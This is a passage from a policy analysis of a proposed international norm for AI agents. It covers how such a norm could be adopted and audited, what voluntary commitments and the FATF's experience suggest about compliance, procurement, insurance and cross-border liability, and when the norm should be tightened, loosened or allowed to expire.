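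| UN process | Years for agreed rules, months for expert reports | Both take part, but the United States rejects global control | Highest | Low, except in expert reports |
| Technical standards bodies | One to several years | Experts from both can take part | Good among engineers, weaker among the public | High |
| Company commitments | Days to months | The developers commit directly, whatever their governments think | Lowest, because companies write their own duties | High if they choose |

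No route does well on all four criteria, so a drafter should divide the norm among the routes. Developers and willing governments could first adopt access limits, approval rules and stop tests, using wording from Singapore and the six agencies. Meanwhile, NIST and the ITU can work on identifiers. UN bodies could gather evidence from countries that host few developers and criticise the draft on those countries' behalf.

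The G20 should agree on a definition of a serious incident. All four speakers at the Security Council wanted better reporting, the Call and the Paris Declaration both mention it, and the channel between Washington and Beijing cannot work well without a shared definition. Agreeing on one also creates no institution, which makes it harder for the United States to reject. If the G20 fails to agree, the Paris signatories could adopt the definition and invite others to use it. If work starts in several forums, the texts may diverge, as the existing ones already have.

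| Subject | What existing texts share | Where they conflict or stop short |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | The Call, Singapore's framework, the AI Act and the British guardrails all want people able to intervene | Singapore wants approval of high-stakes actions; the AI Act covers only high-risk systems; the Call names no actions |
| Testing | The Call and Paris both support independent evaluation | The Call wants testing to be mandatory; Paris lets developers judge when outside evaluation is appropriate |
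| Stopping | Paris, Singapore's framework and the AI Act all include a way to stop AI | Paris relies on developers, Singapore mainly on deployers and the AI Act mainly on providers; none sets a time limit |
| Incidents | The Call, Paris, the AI Act and the US–China channel all involve reports or alerts | The AI Act requires actual harm; Paris also mentions warning signs; the channel has no public list of incidents |
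| Internal use | Paris covers shutdown during training and internal use, and California's law covers incidents there | The Call asks for testing before deployment; the AI Act may not apply before a model reaches the EU market |
| Access limits | Singapore and the six agencies both advise giving agents only the access they need | The Call and Paris do not mention them |
| Agent identifiers | NIST and the ITU are both working on them | No agreed text settles which agents must carry one |
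| New institutions | The Call and Paris both leave room for further cooperation | The Call suggests exploring an institution, Paris only a possible mechanism; the United States rejects global governance, while China supports it |
| Poorer countries | The Call and Paris both want evaluation to be accessible across regions | Neither provides money or computing power |

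## Checking compliance and judging whether the norm works

Anyone judging a norm has to ask separately whether governments and companies adopted it, whether they follow it, and whether it reduced harm. For example, the German pump manufacturer might sign a norm that includes a cap on what its purchasing agent can spend, but its bank might not enforce the cap, or suppliers might still get as many mistaken orders.

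Adoption is the easiest thing to count and the least informative. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined descriptions of models and other AI material on Hugging Face. Of the 1,394 that mentioned the EU's AI Act, 1,128 mostly stated who was responsible for complying, without explaining how anyone did so. Many governments are also poorly prepared to check compliance. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. The share was also below 30% for arrangements to restrict what AI systems are permitted to do.

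### What an outsider can check

| Duty | What an outsider could inspect | What a company could fake | A check that is harder to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Account permissions and payment settings | Stricter settings on the day of the inspection | The bank's list of past payments, and an unannounced attempt to exceed the cap |
| Agent identifiers | Signed requests in websites' records | Identifiers on some agents while others pose as people | Giving the company's agent a job on a website that the auditor runs |
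| Logs | A sample of entries | Missing sessions or invented entries | The supplier's and the bank's records of the same orders |
| Human oversight | Reviewers' workloads, planted-error results and stopping times | Tests rehearsed with the best staff | Errors that the auditor plants, and stops that the auditor orders without warning |
| Incident reports | The reports and the quarterly totals | Silence, or a serious event filed as a minor one | Victims' reports, insurance claims and employees who come forward |

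Access limits are the easiest to verify because an auditor can try to break them. If she has the purchasing agent attempt an unapproved payment of €5,001 and the bank refuses it, the cap works that day. She can check the bank's records to see whether it also worked last month.

Incident reports are the hardest to verify, because a company that hides its incidents looks the same as one that had none. Victims' records can help reveal hidden incidents. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* notes that Hugging Face had contained the July intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, so investigators would have had evidence even if OpenAI had kept quiet.

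*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. This is convincing for spending caps and stop tests, which an auditor can repeat, but less so for incidents inside a laboratory, where the auditor depends on the developer's own logs and staff.

A reviewer has to be free to report bad news. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they follow their own safety policies, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Such a review is better than none, but a company that commissions its own reviewer can hire a more lenient one next time.

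Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and their plants cut pollution. A norm for AI agents could include all three changes.

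### How many deployments to audit

An auditor can't inspect every agent, so she has to sample. If a share *p* of the deployments on a long list break the rule and she picks *n* of them at random, her chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Deployments checked | Chance of finding a breach if 5% break the rule | Chance if 0.5% break it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 26% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 78% |
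| 600 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

If an audit of 60 randomly chosen deployments finds no breaches, that is good evidence that fewer than about 5% of deployments break the rule, but poor evidence that almost none do. If 500 of 100,000 deployments were in breach, the auditor would miss all of them about three times in four.

These figures hold only if she recognises every breach she sees. If faked records hid half of the breaches from her, her chance of finding at least one in 60 deployments would fall from 95% to 78% in the first case and from 26% to 14% in the second.

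She can do better by sampling where breaches matter most. Suppose all 500 breaches are among the 10,000 deployments in tier 3, whose agents can take actions that are hard to undo. The breach rate there is 5%, so a random sample of 60 from that tier would again give her a 95% chance of finding at least one. She should still check some deployments in the lower tiers, because companies choose their own tier and some will choose one that is too low.

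Auditing a larger sample of agents will not catch those missing from the list. A company that leaves its 20 riskiest agents off the list can pass every audit. The list should therefore come from the developers and cloud hosts that bill for the agents' use, with the deployer's own list as a cross-check. It will still miss agents built on open-weight models that companies run on their own machines.

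### How voluntary norms have fared

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments to test models and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model parameters from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

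The study measures what companies could show in public, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security scored zero if it had not published a description of it, even though most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything. A company could also score a point for something it would have done anyway. This uncertainty arises because the White House gave nobody the job of monitoring the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence, apply to a particular kind of company and require a public report, for example after six months.

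At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 20 companies made a more specific promise, to publish a safety framework that sets out when a model would be too dangerous to develop or release. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 that did. The other eight include all three Chinese signatories (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

A company could keep the promise by publishing a framework that committed it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on each one would have scored 54%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important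 steps like pausing development, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had broken its commitments.

Companies also rewrote the documents. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a different or non-binding text. When developers published an account of a revision, it did not specify exactly what had changed in 64% of cases. In 30%, it did not even mention the kind of commitment affected. Language models did much of the coding and no one independent of Zhu checked it, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Reviewers for a separate safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause at specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities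 grow* (2026).

Zhu proposes that developers list every significant change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, though not of its largest. A norm for agents should require such a list from any company that adapts the common text.

Website crawlers offer a closer comparison with agents. Since 1994, websites have used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone, but crawlers can ignore it. In a study published in 2025, researchers at Duke University varied the instructions on their institution's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots complied less with stricter instructions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely read the file. TollBit, a company that helps websites charge bots for access, reported that AI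 bots ignored the file in about 3% of their requests in late 2024 and 13% in mid-2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but both findings suggest that crawlers comply mainly when they give up little by doing so.

States have done no better where the stakes were high. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace. One is that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. All UN members have since endorsed the norms, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate, because states deny their attacks and proof may take years. The norms have still been useful to accusers, who can cite a standard that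 the accused government accepted.

In September 2015, China and the United States promised each other not to steal trade secrets by hacking. By mid-2016, the security company FireEye had seen a steep fall in break-ins by Chinese groups. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise can't have caused all of it.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, has had more influence on what countries do. Its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. Experts from other countries examine each country's laws, visit to see whether they work in practice, and publish separate ratings for the laws and for how well they work. A country with serious gaps may go on a public "grey list" until it fixes them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the money flowing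 into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% ten years earlier. But 97% of the 120 countries assessed got low or moderate ratings for how well their banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so nobody can show whether the harm has fallen.

### What made the difference

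FATF assessed every country against the same detailed text, which no country could rewrite for itself, and banks acted on the results. AI companies, by contrast, wrote and revised their own frameworks. Partly for this reason, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates their voluntary commitments as the weakest of the institutional designs it compares. Websites can detect a crawler that disobeys their instructions, but it can return under another name. Victims of cyberattacks can see the damage but often can't prove who caused it in time to respond.

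An agent norm could copy much of what worked for FATF. Governments would maintain the text, outsiders would test deployments against it, and banks, buyers and insurers would use the published results. Fixed wording alone is not enough to secure compliance, since crawlers ignore robots.txt even though its rules are simple.

FATF's pressure also falls unevenly. Ghana was on the grey list from 2018 to 2021. The United States has never been on it, although in 2016 reviewers gave it the lowest rating for transparency of company ownership. A list of countries with careless agents would probably also hurt a small country far more than the United States, which hosts most leading developers. Publishing results for companies would be fairer and more effective, because OpenAI needs customers in Europe and Asia even if the US government ignores the results.

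### Buyers, insurers and regulators

**Procurement** contracts can make a norm binding on suppliers without a new law. A ministry buying an agent can require limits on the agent's access, recent results from tests of whether it can be stopped, and the right to send an auditor. The ministry can sue a supplier that breaks the contract. These terms also bind foreign suppliers. A small clinic can't negotiate such terms with a large developer, so governments should publish standard clauses that any buyer can use. But a buyer that urgently wants the product may not enforce its own terms.

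**Insurance** could reward caution with lower premiums. If a spending cap and tested backups reduced a company's expected losses by €2,000 a year, an insurer could offer most of that as a discount. But insurers need to know how often agents fail, and hardly anyone publishes those figures. Some insurers would rather not cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Insurance also does little for outsiders harmed by an agent unless the law makes the insured company pay for their losses.

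**Market access** is the strongest form of pressure where a regulator can use it. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the AI Act lets European authorities demand documents, inspect premises without notice, fine companies and have a system withdrawn from the market.

They find the system around these powers much weaker. Providers usually assess their own products, including whether the strict rules apply. In one expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40% did not clearly fit a risk category. The provider of a high-risk system must design a way for people to oversee the agent, but the deployer has no clear duty to put it into practice. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems while the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so an agent built by one company on another's model may fall under both.

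A shortage of staff is another problem. The AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, across six units that also had many other tasks, while METR had 30 working almost entirely on the risks of agents. The Office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. An international norm could reduce the shortage if authorities accepted each other's audits, so that Germany and South Korea, for example, would not both have to test the same agent.

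### Liability across borders

Liability makes a careless company pay for harm to others, which a spending cap or a good reputation may not do. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but experts doubt that American law covers agents that act against their developers' wishes. Given the gaps that Rossini found for developers, the White House is relying on lawsuits where victims are least certain to win.

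Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that the law is still based on a simple chain of developer, deployer and user. When several agents are involved, a victim may not be able to find out whose agent caused the harm. She wants governments to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring records that show whose agent it was.

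The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers some agents. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for lost money. A patient injured by an agent's wrong prescription could claim compensation. The pump manufacturer could not use the directive to recover the €63,000 it spent on 4,500 unwanted bearings, and would have to rely on its contract. Contracts may not help either, since ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

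A separate EU directive on AI liability might have filled some of these gaps, but the Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents, some concerning harm that agents cause in tests before they are sold. EU lawmakers are split over bringing the rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

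*Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises an article by the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch, who argues that existing liability law needs only targeted changes to deal with agents. He thinks the difficult cases are limited to complex systems and those that benefit third parties. That seems right for an agent that one company runs on its own accounts. A think tank called interface points to a more radical model, a British law that moves liability from the person in a self-driving car to the manufacturer or software developer. Applying this to every agent would be a mistake, because a deployer who no longer paid for accidents would have less reason to limit what the agent can reach. Developers should be liable for faults in the model, but deployers should remain liable for the access they gave it.

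Even a good law may not help a victim abroad. Suppose a Dutch company's AI agent deletes a Ghanaian hospital's bookings. The hospital must find out whose agent it was, get the logs, establish that a court has jurisdiction and then have the judgment enforced where the company keeps its money. A norm can't create a right to compensation, but it could make the first two steps much easier if deployers give their agents identifiers and preserve records. Under the norm, deployers could also name someone in each major market who can accept legal papers on their behalf.

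### Measuring whether harm fell

The number of reported incidents is a misleading measure of success. Suppose agents cause 100 serious incidents in the year before the norm, and companies report 30 of them. If the norm halves the number of incidents but raises the reporting rate to 90%, reports will rise to 45 the next year even though incidents have fallen to 50.

Governments therefore need a measure that doesn't depend on deployers. Every year they could ask the same random sample of hospitals, suppliers and banks how often outside agents had harmed them. Governments should run the first survey before the norm takes effect, to get a baseline. They should also adjust the results for the amount of work agents do, which may triple in a year.

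A drop in a small number of incidents can also be due to chance. Suppose a country has ten serious incidents in one year and five in the next. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, five or fewer of those 15 incidents would fall in the second year about 15% of the time. Audits need large samples for the same reason. Auditors would need to check about 900 deployments in each year to reliably detect a fall in the breach rate from 5% to 2.5%. A sample of 60 can reveal widespread neglect but is too small to measure modest progress.

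Harm might also fall because developers had made models safer. To separate that effect from the norm's, governments could compare countries that adopted the norm early with similar countries that used the same models but adopted it later. The comparison would probably understate the norm's benefit, because careful agents from countries that adopted it would also cause fewer accidents in countries that had not.

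Besides harm, reviewers should track the share of leading developers that have adopted the norm, the breach rate in tier 3, the share of planted errors that human reviewers catch, the time it takes to stop an agent, and the cost of compliance for small companies.

### When to change the norm

If governments adopted the norm in March 2027, they could check the first audit results that September and hold a full review in March 2028. A longer gap would be risky because agents are improving quickly. Another intrusion as large as the one at Hugging Face should trigger a review within 60 days. The reviewers should judge each duty separately, since spending caps might work while identifiers fail.

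| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 5% of tier 3 deployments break a duty, and those that do cause more harm | Tighten: more audits, standard contract clauses and, if these fail, national law |
| Deployers follow the duty, but agents cause serious harm in a way it does not cover | Tighten: add a duty for that kind of harm |
| Deployers who break the duty cause no more harm than those who follow it | Loosen: make the duty optional in lower tiers and test it again |
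| Small companies give up safe, low-access agents because of the paperwork | Loosen: cut the records required in tiers 1 and 2 |
| More deployers disguise their agents after services start asking for identifiers | Suspend the identifier duty until services stop blocking agents that identify themselves |
| Two reviews in a row find good compliance and no less harm than in similar countries outside the norm | Drop the duty |

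Reviewers should be careful with the third finding, because the deployers who ignore a duty may be those whose agents were harmless to begin with. Reviewers should therefore compare agents that have similar access and do similar work.

Governments rarely abolish a rule that has no determined opponents, even if it achieves nothing. The norm should therefore expire in March 2030 unless its members vote to renew it. The audit results and harm figures should be published at least three months before the vote.
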